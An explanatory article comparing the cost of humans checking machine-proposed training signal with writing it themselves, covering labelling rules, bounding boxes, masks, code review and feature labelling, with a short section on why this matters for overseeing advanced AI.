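# Checking versus writing training signal: when human verification is cheaper, and what that means for overseeing AI

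## What it means to check training signal instead of writing it

Supervision, also called training signal, is any information that indicates to a machine learning system which outputs are right. It can be a label on one example, a rule that labels many examples, a demonstration of a good answer, a choice between two answers, or a verdict on a single answer. Supervision is expensive when only specialists can supply it, as in much of medicine. One proposal for getting more supervision from each hour of their work is to have people write a small amount, let a machine propose more, and accept or reject what it proposes.

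Sorting film reviews into positive and negative is a convenient example because researchers have worked on it for more than twenty years and anyone can follow it without special training. A standard dataset from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Suppose the training reviews had no labels and an expert had one hour to help.

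### Three ways to spend the hour

The expert could read reviews and label them one at a time. Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Weak Supervision*, timed people doing this on IMDb and found a mean of 24.3 seconds per review, or about 148 reviews an hour. Roughly 9% of the labels disagreed with the reviewer's own rating. An hour of labeling therefore yields about 135 correct labels and 13 wrong ones, and leaves more than 24,800 reviews unlabeled. The usual way to get more from that hour is active learning, in which the system chooses which questions to ask the person. It can skip a review it already classifies with confidence and ask about one where it gives both labels nearly even odds.

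The expert could instead write rules. A feature is a simple property of an input, such as containing the word "superb". A labelling rule, which many papers call a labelling function, ties a label to a feature. For example, a rule could label a review positive if it contains "superb" and otherwise abstain, giving no label. A rule λ maps each review x to +1 for positive, −1 for negative or 0 for abstaining. Its coverage is the share of reviews it labels, P(λ(x) ≠ 0). Its precision is the share of those labels that are correct, P(λ(x) = y | λ(x) ≠ 0), where y is the true label. If the "superb" rule had a coverage of 2% and a precision of 80% (both figures are invented), it would label 500 of the 25,000 reviews, 400 of them correctly.

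Such labels are noisy, and they conflict whenever a review contains both "superb" and "boring". Weak supervision means training on many of these noisy, automatically applied labels instead of hand-made ones. In the version that Boecking and colleagues use, a statistical model first estimates how reliable each rule is, using only the pattern of agreement and disagreement among the rules. A rule that often contradicts several others that agree with each other is probably a poor one. This step needs no true labels, but it assumes that rules make their errors independently, and a sarcastic review could easily make the "superb" and "wonderful" rules wrong together. The model then assigns every review a probability of being positive. An ordinary classifier trains on those probabilities and learns from the rest of the text too, so it can sort reviews that no rule matches.

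The remaining option is for a machine, the proposer, to suggest rules and for the expert, the checker, to judge them. A candidate is a piece of supervision that the proposer has produced and the checker hasn't yet accepted. Many systems start from a seed, the small amount of supervision that people write before the machine proposes more. For example, a rough first classifier could sort the reviews using "superb" and "boring" as a seed. A search for words that appear mostly on one side might then produce the candidates "waste, so negative" and "Spielberg, so positive". The expert would accept the first and reject the second. This is active learning with questions about features or rules instead of whole reviews, so it is called feature-based active learning.

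Without the expert, the procedure becomes a form of self-training, in which a model trains on its own confident, unchecked predictions. This takes no human time, but a system that adopted the Spielberg rule would use it to label more reviews, train on those labels, and become more confident in the mistake.

### The argument for checking

Lang and Poon (2020) argue for checking in *Self-supervised self-supervision by combining deep learning and probabilistic logic*, which introduces S4, a system that combines self-training with proposals for an expert to check. Experts can easily write a small seed of rules, they say, because the most salient ones come to mind first. Listing the less salient ones grows tedious and difficult, but "given a candidate, it's generally much easier for experts to validate it." So people should spend their time writing the seed and judging candidates, and leave the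 search for candidates to the machine.

Lang and Poon offer this as a reason for their design and do not test it. No person wrote or checked anything in their experiments. A simulated oracle, a program that answers from the known correct labels, stood in for the expert. Even the seed came from a classifier that had trained on the true labels, and by default it consisted of that classifier's top words for each class. This amounts to assuming that the first words to occur to an expert are also the most useful ones statistically. (They also tried seeds drawn at random from the classifier's 100 best words per class, which still makes for a remarkably well-informed expert.)

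The argument bundles together three claims:

- Recognising a good rule is easier than recalling one.
- Giving a verdict takes less time than composing something.
- One verdict can label many examples.

They rest on different evidence, and any of them can be false while the others hold.

#### Recognising and recalling

Psychologists have long distinguished recognition from recall, and recognition is generally easier. On one account, recalling a word takes a search through memory and then a decision about whatever the search turns up, while recognising a word takes only the decision. Recall can therefore fail at either step. But the psychologist Endel Tulving and colleagues arranged memory tests in which people recalled words that they had failed to recognise shortly before.

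In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two computer science graduate students to think up words that would indicate a positive or negative film review. They classified 1,400 reviews, half of them positive, by counting the words from each student's list. The two lists were 58% and 64% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

The students' words were sensible ("dazzling", "phenomenal", "unwatchable", "hideous"), but they seem to have covered too few reviews. With the weaker list, 75% of reviews ended in a tie between positive and negative, mostly because they contained none of the words. The researchers then made a list after a quick look at word counts. It had seven positive and seven negative entries, about as many as the students had offered, but it scored 69% and left only 16% of reviews tied. Its entries included "still" for positive and the question mark for negative.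 Pang and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would think of those unprompted, but both make sense once seen, since disappointed reviewers ask what the director was thinking and forgiving ones write that the film was still worth seeing.

Three lists are not much evidence, and the word counts included the reviews used for scoring, which makes the last list look better than it should. Still, this is close to the situation Lang and Poon describe, with real people, and it supports their point about recall while casting some doubt on their seed. The words the students first thought of were plausible, but too few reviewers use them.

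Boecking and colleagues describe the same difficulty in sorting messages from online discussion groups. Someone who comes across a post mentioning Salman Rushdie may realise that the name of a well-known atheist is a good sign that a message belongs to the atheism group. The rule seems obvious afterwards, but only because that person happened to see the right post. In the researchers' experience, good rules become hard to devise after the first few, because each new one has to match a fair number of documents and add something the existing rules miss.

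Hindsight of this kind can mislead a checker. Someone who sees the rule "still, so positive" will probably find a reason why it should be true, and might have found an equally good reason for "still, so negative". A rule that makes sense on sight is plausible, but it isn't necessarily precise.

#### Verdicts and compositions

Boecking and colleagues measured how long checking takes, though their measurements do not quite test the claim. They showed people one candidate rule at a time, with the option of viewing four snippets from documents it matched. On IMDb, judging a rule took a mean of 6.0 seconds, compared with 24.3 seconds for labelling a review (the medians were 3.2 and 19 seconds). The gap was far smaller on Amazon product reviews, with means of 8.3 seconds for a rule and 10.3 for a review. Nine people took part across the user experiments, all with a background in computer science.

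Both tasks in this comparison, however, involve judging rather than writing. People read a review or a rule and pick one of two answers. The timings show that they can judge a short rule faster than a long review. The study didn't time people writing rules, so the claim that judging a rule takes less time than inventing one rests here on the reported difficulty of inventing them. The claim is believable, particularly for the twentieth or fiftieth rule. It may well be false for the first few, because typing "superb" takes no longer than reading it and clicking a button, which is why Lang and Poon leave the seed to people.

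#### One verdict, many labels

At a mean of 6.0 seconds per verdict, an expert can judge 600 rules in an hour, and each accepted rule labels every review it matches. Labelling many reviews at once accounts for most of the apparent time saved over labelling single reviews. It has little to do with checking, because a rule the expert writes by hand labels exactly as many reviews as the same rule suggested by a machine. Any advantage of checking rules over writing them must therefore come from recognition and time.

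A rule with coverage c and precision p, applied to N examples, produces pcN correct labels and (1 − p)cN wrong ones. The gain from the rule is the difference, (2p − 1)cN, which is 300 for the invented "superb" rule. A rule with a precision of 50% has no gain however many reviews it matches, because on two balanced classes it does no better than random guessing. Boecking and colleagues derive the same quantity per example, (2p − 1)c, from a lower bound on how often the combined labels are right, and use it to rank rules.

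Errors are multiplied too. Approving a wrong candidate is a false acceptance. If a checker accepted a rule with 10% coverage and 40% precision, it would add 1,500 wrong labels and 1,000 correct ones to the training data, whereas a mistake on a single review adds only one wrong label. If enough other rules match the same reviews, their agreement with one another may later reveal the bad rule.

### Why overseers of AI care

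The people who train and oversee advanced AI systems hope that checking can do more than save time, because someone who could not produce an answer may still be able to judge it. Checking saves only time on a task like judging a film review, which anyone who can read can do. Much training already depends on checking. Developers once relied heavily on demonstrations, which are answers that people write for the system to imitate. *Users as Annotators* (2025) contrasts these with comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers from a model, and calls comparisons more scalable, though large companies still employ full-time teams to make them.

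*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language model, reports that many people on the project initially preferred to train it on written answers. But the quality of the writing varied, the model learned from the poor answers as well as the good, and the skill of the best writers limited what it could learn. People could still usefully compare answers that were better than any they could have written. The team drew this conclusion from its own experience, without a controlled test. Lambert's textbook on training with such comparisons, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise treats it as a core intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert adds that the preferred answer need only be better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. It is unclear how much of the comparing people still do, since developers also use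 AI systems for it and Lambert reports that the balance in the latest models is unknown.

Scalable oversight is the field that studies how far human judgement can stretch, and its founding definitions describe two different shortages. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) addresses a shortage of time. In its example, a user could properly assess an office-cleaning robot's work by spending a few hours on it, but nobody can do that for every training example, so the system has to learn from a limited number of careful judgements and many quick approximations. The paper's list of possible remedies includes having users supply rules that each generate many weak labels, and extending a small initial set of labelling rules. The idea behind the film-review example was thus part of the oversight agenda early on.

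By 2022 the emphasis had moved to supervising models that may be more capable than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that remains effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. It describes the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight more generally as enabling a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably.

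The 2022 definition requires much more of a checker than Lang and Poon's argument does. A film expert who accepts "still, so positive" could have found that rule alone in an afternoon of reading reviews, and can test it against them. The overseer Bowman and colleagues describe could not have produced the answer in any amount of time, and may lack the knowledge to test it. Comparisons between answers are routine in training, but the public record does not show regular use of methods built for this harder situation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

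## When a check costs less than an answer

Checking saves time only if good candidates are common enough to repay the time spent on bad ones. Let w be the time a person takes to write an item, v the time to check a candidate, and p the share of candidates that are acceptable. An item can be a label, a rule, or a box drawn around an object in a photograph. Writing everything by hand costs w per item. Suppose instead that the person checks one candidate per item and writes the item by hand whenever the candidate is bad. Every item then costs one check, and a share 1 − p of them also cost the full writing time, so the average cost is

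v + (1 − p)w.

This is less than w exactly when v/w < p. If a check takes a tenth as long as writing, checking saves time when more than one candidate in ten is acceptable, even if a person rejects most of what the machine proposes.

The person could also reject a bad candidate and ask for another. If each new candidate has the same chance p of being acceptable, getting an acceptable one takes 1/p checks on average, at a cost of v/p. This is less than w when v/w < p, the same condition as before, so whenever checking is worthwhile, asking again is cheaper than writing by hand. But p often falls after a rejection, because an item whose first candidate was bad is usually a hard one.

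Someone also has to build the proposer. If that takes a fixed F hours of human work, checking candidates and replacing the rejected ones by hand recovers those hours only after F/(pw − v) items. But one accepted candidate can label many items, which favours checking. If it labels m items that would each take time w to label by hand, the break-even acceptance rate falls from v/w to v/(mw). With the film-review timings (6.0 seconds to judge a rule, 24.3 to label a review), the break-even rate is 25% for a rule that labels one review and 0.05% for a rule that matches 500, ignoring wrong labels. The factor m disappears if the alternative is to write rules by hand.

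All these formulas assume that checkers make no mistakes. Wrongly rejecting good candidates only lowers p. False acceptances are a bigger problem because they make checking seem to save more time than it does. Someone who approved everything without looking would have a v near zero and a p of 100%. A time saving therefore means little without a measure of the accepted items' quality.

### Drawing boxes and judging them

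Image annotation is a good test of the formulas because researchers have timed both the writing and the checking. Training a program to find dogs or bicycles in photographs usually takes thousands of bounding boxes, which are rectangles that fit tightly around an object. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, trained such detectors without anyone drawing a box. They started from photographs whose labels named the objects present but not their positions, and from a weak detector trained on those labels alone. Then they repeated a loop:

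1. The detector proposes one box for each kind of object in each photograph.
2. A person answers yes or no. The right answer is yes if the overlap with the ideal box is at least 0.5, where overlap means the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
3. The detector retrains on the accepted boxes.
4. Where the person said no, the program rules out every possible box that overlaps the rejected one by 0.5 or more, and the retrained detector proposes the best of those that remain.

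Five annotators averaged 1.6 seconds per verdict on a box. The researchers used drawing times of 26 seconds per box, or 42 with quality control, from an earlier annotation project. Checking would therefore save time if annotators accepted more than about 6% of boxes, or 4% against the slower drawing time, and the weak detector placed 43% of its boxes correctly before any checking. Checking took 5.8 hours, while drawing would have taken an estimated 33 or 53 hours, about 6 to 9 times as long. At 1.6 seconds each, 5.8 hours is about 13,000 verdicts for roughly 4,550 boxes, or nearly three per box.

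The checked boxes produced a less accurate detector than the drawn ones, though. The detectors scored 45% and 51% respectively on mean average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 100%. With a larger network and more photographs, the scores were 58% and 66%. The factor of 6 to 9 therefore compares the time needed for a worse detector with the time needed for a better one. Holding the time fixed is fairer, and checking still does much better. In 5.8 hours, drawing produced a detector that scored only 33%, or 30% at the slower drawing speed.

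Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried asking annotators whether each bad box covered part of the object, contained all of it but was too large, mixed part of it with background, or missed it. In simulation, this extra information made the search for the object more efficient. With real people, each answer took 2.4 seconds instead of 1.6, the total time rose to 7.7 hours, and the detector was no better.

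### What happened when drawing got faster

The large time saving depended on drawing being slow. In 2017 the same four researchers introduced a quicker method called extreme clicking, in which the annotator clicks on the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of the object. This takes about 7 seconds per box. At that speed someone could have drawn all 4,550 boxes in under nine hours. The saving from checking would have shrunk from a factor of 6–9 to about 1.5, and drawing would still have produced the better detector.

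Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation*, derived the same break-even condition and extended it to candidates of differing quality. Their rule is to estimate each candidate's chance of acceptance, show the annotator the candidates in descending order of that chance, stop when it falls to v/w, and have the annotator draw the box by hand. They prove that this minimises the expected time if the estimates are right and the verdicts are independent. They tested it with a simulated annotator who took 1.8 seconds to check a box and either 25.5 or 7 seconds to draw one. The table gives the mean seconds per box for simpler strategies, under a strict standard requiring an overlap of 0.7.

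| Setting | Draw every box | Check one candidate, then draw if needed | Keep checking, draw only if every candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drawing, weak detector | 25.5 | 23.0 | 42.3 |
| Fast drawing, weak detector | 7.0 | 7.6 | 31.8 |
| Fast drawing, strong detector | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.8 |

Solving the formula v + (1 − p)w for p, using the middle column, gives the weak detector an acceptance rate of about 17%. That is above the 7% break-even rate for slow drawing, so a single check helps in the top row, but below the 26% rate for fast drawing, so it hurts in the next. The strong detector's acceptance rate is about 76%, and there one check halves the cost.

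The last column shows why it is risky to assume that p stays constant. At 17%, the formula v/p predicts about 11 seconds per box, but the simulation took 31.8. After several rejections, most of the remaining photographs are ones the detector can't handle, so nearly all further checks on them are wasted. Even with the strong detector, checking took longer than plain drawing when the annotator had to keep checking to the end. Konyushkova and colleagues' rule avoids this by stopping the checks early, but with fast drawing and a weak detector it could reduce the time per box only from 7.0 to 6.8 seconds.

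Google's Open Images dataset shows the same pattern with real annotators at a much larger scale. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes how annotators produced the first 1.5 million boxes by checking a detector's candidates, with at most four attempts per object and the stricter overlap threshold of 0.7. A check took 3.5 seconds. Annotators accepted 48% of the initial detector's best candidates and 70% of the final detector's, after several rounds of retraining. If the acceptance rate p were constant, each box would take between 5.0 and 7.3 seconds. The measured average was 8.5 seconds because it includes the later attempts and the objects for which no candidate passed.

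At 8.5 seconds per box, checking was still three times as fast as the old way of drawing. But extreme clicking, a faster way to draw boxes, became available during the project, and trained annotators needed only 7.4 seconds per box with it. Kuznetsova and colleagues describe the two times as about the same and add that the drawn boxes were more accurate and the method easier to deploy. Since checking no longer saved time, they switched to extreme clicking, and annotators drew the remaining 13.1 million training boxes by hand.

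### Outlines that take a minute and a half

Checking should do better where writing is slow and the proposer is strong. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance2Action*, needed masks that mark every pixel of the part of an object a robot would have to touch, such as a drawer handle. Making a mask from scratch takes about 90 seconds. Their proposer combines a language model, which places corrective clicks on an image, with SAM 3, a general-purpose model that turns text or clicks into masks.

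In an audit of 500 masks of parts on single objects, reviewers accepted 76.6%, corrected 21.2% and rejected 2.2%, taking 4.5 seconds per mask. The break-even acceptance rate is 4.5/90, or 5%, so the actual rate was about fifteen times break-even. For another 500 masks, from cluttered scenes with several objects, reviewers accepted 65.4%, corrected 30.2% and rejected 4.4%. Each review took 10.4 seconds, which raises break-even to about 12%.

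It is unclear whether the review time includes the corrections. The reviewers had tools for correcting masks by clicking, and Liu and colleagues credit the saving to "verification and targeted edits", which suggests that it does. They give no breakdown. The two readings set bounds on the cost:

- If the 4.5 seconds include the corrections, only the rejected masks need redrawing, and the average is 4.5 + 0.022 × 90, or about 6.5 seconds per mask.
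- If they don't, and annotators redrew every mask that reviewers did not accept outright, the average is 4.5 + 0.234 × 90, or about 26 seconds.

For cluttered scenes, the same bounds are about 14 and 42 seconds. Checking is much faster by any of these figures, even under the pessimistic assumption that masks had to be redrawn, when most needed only a few clicks.

The time per mask leaves out the parts for which the machine proposed nothing, because a reviewer who sees only proposed masks spends no time on them. In the audit of cluttered scenes, the proposals covered only 78.2% of the valid parts. If annotators drew the missing ones at 90 seconds each, the average time per part would rise to between 31 and 52 seconds. That still saves a good deal of time, but p measures only the quality of the proposed masks, so a proposer could raise it by proposing none for the difficult parts.

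Then there is the fixed cost. The team hand-annotated about 18,000 masks to help train the proposer, which at 90 seconds each is some 450 hours. With the costs just given for cluttered scenes, the proposer would have to cover roughly 27,000 to 43,000 parts before it had saved that much time. The hand-made masks are also part of the finished dataset, so charging all of them to the proposer is too harsh. Still, a small project might never earn the money back. (The team also used about 40,000 masks that other researchers had already made, and paid nothing for those.)

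### A saving that leaves out the checking

Reported time savings are not always timed directly. *TAU-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of videos of abnormal events, such as road accidents, in which a mask tracks the person or vehicle at the centre of the event from frame to frame. A chain of models proposed the tracks. Of the 1,454 in the final collection, 880 were automatic proposals that passed human inspection, and annotators redid or refined the other 574 by hand. Yang and colleagues report that the system cut human labour on tracks from 132.1 hours to 52.1, a saving of 60.5%.

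The acceptance rate, 880 out of 1,454, is also 60.5%. Multiplying 132.1 hours by the share of tracks that needed repair gives 52.1 hours, the figure listed under "actual repair labor". Likewise, annotators repaired 41.1% of the written captions, and 41.1% of 65.2 hours is the reported 26.8 hours. The team seems to have calculated these savings from the acceptance rates instead of timing the work, and the text describes the combined workload as estimated. In terms of the formula, they report (1 − p)w and leave out v.

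For video, the checking time v could be large. Annotators inspected each track frame by frame for errors such as a mask that jumps from one person to another. The 80 hours supposedly saved come to 198 seconds for each of the 1,454 tracks, so the saving would vanish if inspection took that long. Three annotators worked on this stage. If all three checked every track, each would have had 66 seconds to inspect an average of 139 masks. That is about half a second per mask, and careful inspection could easily take longer.

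The true saving probably wasn't zero. Tracks drawn entirely by hand would also have needed some inspection, and two reviewers did check the repaired ones. Touching up a track may also take less time than drawing it from scratch. Yang and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of 60.5%, but they don't give the quantity needed to tell whether that saved 80 hours or ten.

### Text, translation and code

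Drawing a box is slow, physical work, but judging one often takes only a glance. In much other work, the person has to do most of the thinking before giving either a verdict or an answer.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) timed 410 paid online workers as they labelled excerpts from conversations about health or about life in Boston. The workers decided which of several themes applied to each excerpt, either unaided or with suggestions from a language model. On the health conversations, they averaged 54.3 seconds unaided and between 66 and 91 seconds with suggestions, depending on the model and on how the suggestions appeared on screen. On the Boston conversations, they averaged 72.2 seconds unaided and 84.4 seconds with suggestions.

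The workers who saw suggestions also had to rate them, and Schroeder and colleagues note that this extra question may account for the increase, so it is safer to conclude that the suggestions saved no time than that they added any. This would make sense if most of the time goes into reading the excerpt and considering the themes. Someone checking a label has to do both, so v would be close to w, and even a perfect proposer would save very little. The workers could have saved time by accepting suggestions without reading. They did lean strongly towards the model's labels, but evidently worked no faster.

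Translation has a better record. Translators have long post-edited, or corrected, machine drafts, and *Time Is Effort* cites several studies from 2009 to 2013 that found this more productive than translating from scratch. Making the checking even faster has proved harder. In *QE4PE* (2025), a program highlighted likely errors in the drafts, but this did not reliably speed up professional post-editors. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators who used the highlights were slower than without them, some taking up to twice as long.

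The evidence on code has changed quickly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. Those who used the code editor Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. Screen recordings showed that they spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output, which is too little to explain the whole slowdown. Failed attempts explain some of the rest. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get the AI to solve a problem, then discarded the result and solved it by hand. The v in the formula has to include all of that time, because the person spends it before knowing whether there is anything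 worth accepting.

That slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025 and estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. Many developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI, so the true speedup was probably larger. In a survey published in May 2026, the median self-reported speedup was threefold, but METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt estimates that large.

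These gains seem to come from writing. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of developers said they spent less time writing code. On average, they reported saving time on five of six tasks, all except reviewing. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on code review. One complained that colleagues saved time by generating material that others then had to correct.

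The formulas leave out the situation behind that complaint. They assume that the same person saves w and spends v, and so will stop using the proposer when v/w is above p. In a software team, the author saves w but a colleague spends v, so the author gains from submitting generated code even when v/w is above p and the team as a whole loses.

Volume makes this worse, because the break-even condition concerns a single item and people produce more candidates when they are easy to produce. If a team submits three times as much code and each piece takes as long to check as before, its reviewers have three times the work, however much time the developers saved in writing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey published in November, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code written by AI agents, and 55% found large changes difficult to review.

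## Asking people about features instead of whole examples

A reviewer may need an hour for a large change to a program, but most people can judge a single word in seconds. Feature-based active learning relies on small questions of this kind, for example whether "tedious" indicates a positive film review, a negative one or neither. A typical system works in a loop:

1. It trains a classifier on the features labelled so far, together with a large stock of unlabelled text.
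2. It gives each remaining feature a score that estimates how much an answer would improve the classifier.
3. It asks the person about the feature with the highest score.
4. The person labels the feature, sometimes with more than one label, or skips it.
5. After a batch of questions, the system retrains and computes new scores.

Labeling a proposed feature differs a little from accepting or rejecting a candidate. The machine proposes a word and the person supplies the label, so a proposal can be useless but not wrong. Skipping a word is the closest equivalent to rejecting a candidate, so p in the break-even condition becomes the share of proposed features that the person can label.

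### What people know about words

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, tested whether people can answer such questions. They chose five sorting tasks, such as telling baseball messages from hockey messages or picking out news about Hurricane Mitch. A program with access to all the correct labels ranked the words and short phrases in each collection by how much their presence reveals about the label. The researchers mixed the top 20 with others from much lower in the ranking and showed them, one at a time, to six graduate students and two employees of a technology company. The participants marked each one "relevant" or "not relevant/don't know" and did not have to say which class it indicated.

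People took 2.82 seconds on average to judge a feature, about a fifth of the 14.31 seconds they took to judge a document. They recognised 65% of the top 20 features, and 58% of the features they marked as relevant were in the top 20. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, which took about 12 minutes to label, found only 38% of the top 20.

One of the features people missed was "ct", a strong sign that a news report is about company earnings. A participant marked it "not relevant/don't know" and realised it stood for cents only when reading the documents. Although the questions were quick to answer, people on average rated features slightly harder to label than documents. *InterActive Feature Selection* (2005), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that those who knew little about a topic found features very hard to label.

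Another participant had no background in finance and often confused reports about earnings with reports about acquisitions. But she found 14 of the 20 best features for the earnings task, with five false alarms. Raghavan and colleagues measured learning speed on a scale where 0 means no faster than learning from random documents and 1 means immediately matching a classifier trained on 1,000 of them. Her answers raised the score from 0.10 to 0.29. This is a small example of a person giving useful supervision on a task she did badly herself, although the simulation that used her answers also took correct document labels from the dataset.

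The same simulation replayed other participants' answers. In each round, the system asked for one document's label and whether each of ten features was relevant. It then multiplied the counts of the relevant features by ten so that the classifier would rely on them more. Raghavan and colleagues compared this with ordinary active learning after equal numbers of documents, a comparison that leaves out the time people spent on features. The table adds that time, using the averages above and assuming ten new features per round. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

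| Task | 7 documents (1.7 min) | 7 documents plus features (4.0 min) | 22 documents (5.2 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

In four minutes, a person could label about 17 documents. A straight line between the scores for 7 and 22 documents gives an estimated score for 17, and on the first four tasks this estimate is within about 0.03 of the score with features. So on those tasks, asking about features gained almost nothing over spending the same time labeling documents. On Hurricane Mitch it gained a great deal, probably because a person knows at once that "Mitch" matters, while a classifier needs many documents to learn that.

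A system could ask fewer questions, and on Hurricane Mitch the questions after the tenth round added little. It could also get more from each answer. An answer of "relevant" made this classifier focus on a word, but the classifier still had to learn from labelled documents which class the word indicated.

### Teaching a model that "call" means contact

In *Active Learning by Labeling Features* (2009), Druck, Settles and McCallum had people label features, and trained models without any labelled documents. The task was to divide text into fields. One dataset contained 300 apartment adverts, in which every token (roughly, a word or number) belongs to one of 11 fields, such as rent, contact or neighbourhood. The other contained 500 references from research papers, with 13 fields, such as author and book title.

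Suppose a person says that "call" indicates the contact field. Generalized expectation criteria turn this into a requirement that the model should, on average, predict "contact" across all occurrences of "call" in the unlabelled adverts. Mann and McCallum (2008) had worked out the version for sequences of tokens in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields*.

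First, the program turns the person's answer into a target distribution g. A single label gets a probability of 1, and multiple labels share it equally. For example, one session labelled "included" as both utilities and features, so each gets a target of 50%.

Next, the program computes the model's current average prediction. If the feature occurs at C positions, the average probability of label y is

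p̄(y) = (1/C) Σ p(y at position i),

where the sum runs over those C positions. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far this average is from the target:

D = Σ g(y) log [g(y) / p̄(y)].

With a single label, the penalty reduces to −log p̄(contact), where p̄(contact) is the average probability the model gives "contact" wherever "call" occurs. The penalty is 1.20 if that average is 30% and 0.11 if it is 90%.

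Finally, training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise the sum of these penalties over all labelled features, plus a term Σ θ²/(2σ²) that discourages large weights. A smaller constant σ discourages them more strongly.

That last term also lets the model learn about words that nobody has labelled. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, give an example in which a person has labelled "puck" as a sign of hockey, and "goal" often appears in the same messages. Suppose the two words always appeared together and needed a combined weight of 2. Putting all of it on "puck" would add 2² = 4 to the sum of squares, but splitting it equally would add only 1² + 1² = 2. Training therefore gives "goal" some of the weight, and the model can then recognise hockey messages that never mention a puck. In a test that sorted messages into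 20 discussion groups, letting weight spread this way raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.70.

Self-training also uses unlabelled text, but it has to commit to labels for individual examples. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, note that such methods typically need continual human intervention to stop them getting worse. Generalized expectation constrains only the average prediction across the examples that contain a feature. The 2008 paper set its target at 90% for the labelled class, which a model can meet by being nearly certain about most messages that contain "puck" and assigning a few to other classes because of their other words. This makes the method more tolerant of imperfect features, but a mistake can still spread. If someone wrongly labelled "puck" as baseball, the model would also learn to associate "goal"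 with baseball.

### Choosing the next question

In principle, the best question is the one whose answer would most reduce the model's uncertainty. Finding it would mean retraining the model for every possible answer to every possible question, which is far too slow. Druck, Settles and McCallum approximated that reduction using the model's uncertainty at the places where a feature occurs.

The uncertainty at position i is the entropy H of the model's prediction there, which is zero when the model is sure and highest when it considers every label equally likely. Adding up the entropies favours common words, because they occur in so many places. Taking the mean favours very rare ones. The compromise, weighted uncertainty, multiplies the mean by the logarithm of the number of occurrences:

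WU = log(C) × (1/C) Σ H(position i).

Some invented figures show the effect:

| Feature | Occurrences | Mean entropy | Total entropy | Weighted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 3.5 |
| "garbage" | 40 | 1.8 | 72 | 6.6 |
| "cul-de-sac" | 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

Total entropy would select "and", which no one can label. Mean entropy would select "cul-de-sac", which would help improve the model's labels at only two positions. Weighted uncertainty selects "garbage", which occurs fairly often, is hard for the model to label, and clearly belongs with utilities.

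The order of the calculation also matters. The researchers tried averaging the predictions for a word and then taking the entropy of the average, but this did no better than asking about the most frequent features. The word "and" occurs in every field, so its average prediction is spread out even if each individual prediction puts nearly all its probability on the right field.

### Ten simulated minutes

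Druck and colleagues compared many ways of choosing questions by using a simulated oracle that skipped features with no clear label. They set its speed by watching real users for ten minutes. The oracle took 4 seconds to label a feature, 2 seconds to skip one, and 0.7 seconds to label a token in an advert.

A token is much quicker to label than a feature, but an advert has a lot of tokens. In one sample, 22 adverts contained 2,540 tokens, or about 115 each. At 0.7 seconds per token, labelling an average advert takes 81 seconds, as long as labelling 20 features. In ten minutes, a person can label about seven adverts or up to 150 features, and each feature label applies wherever the feature occurs.

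The table gives the share of tokens that the trained models labelled correctly after ten simulated minutes.

| What the oracle labelled | Apartments | References |
|---|---|---|
| Whole examples, chosen by uncertainty | 57.9% | 83.2% |
| Random features | 64.8% | 83.7% |
| The most frequent features | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| Features chosen by weighted uncertainty | 74.6% | 88.1% |

For comparison, labelling the 22 randomly chosen adverts would take half an hour and gave an accuracy of only 66.1%.

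On apartments, asking about frequent features provided 13.7 of the 16.7 points gained over labelling whole adverts. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking about features at all, and choosing them more carefully added only three points. Frequency is a fairly strong baseline for apartments, though, and weighted uncertainty beat random features by almost ten points. On references, asking about frequent features did worse than labelling whole references, and the method was worthwhile only with a good choice of features.

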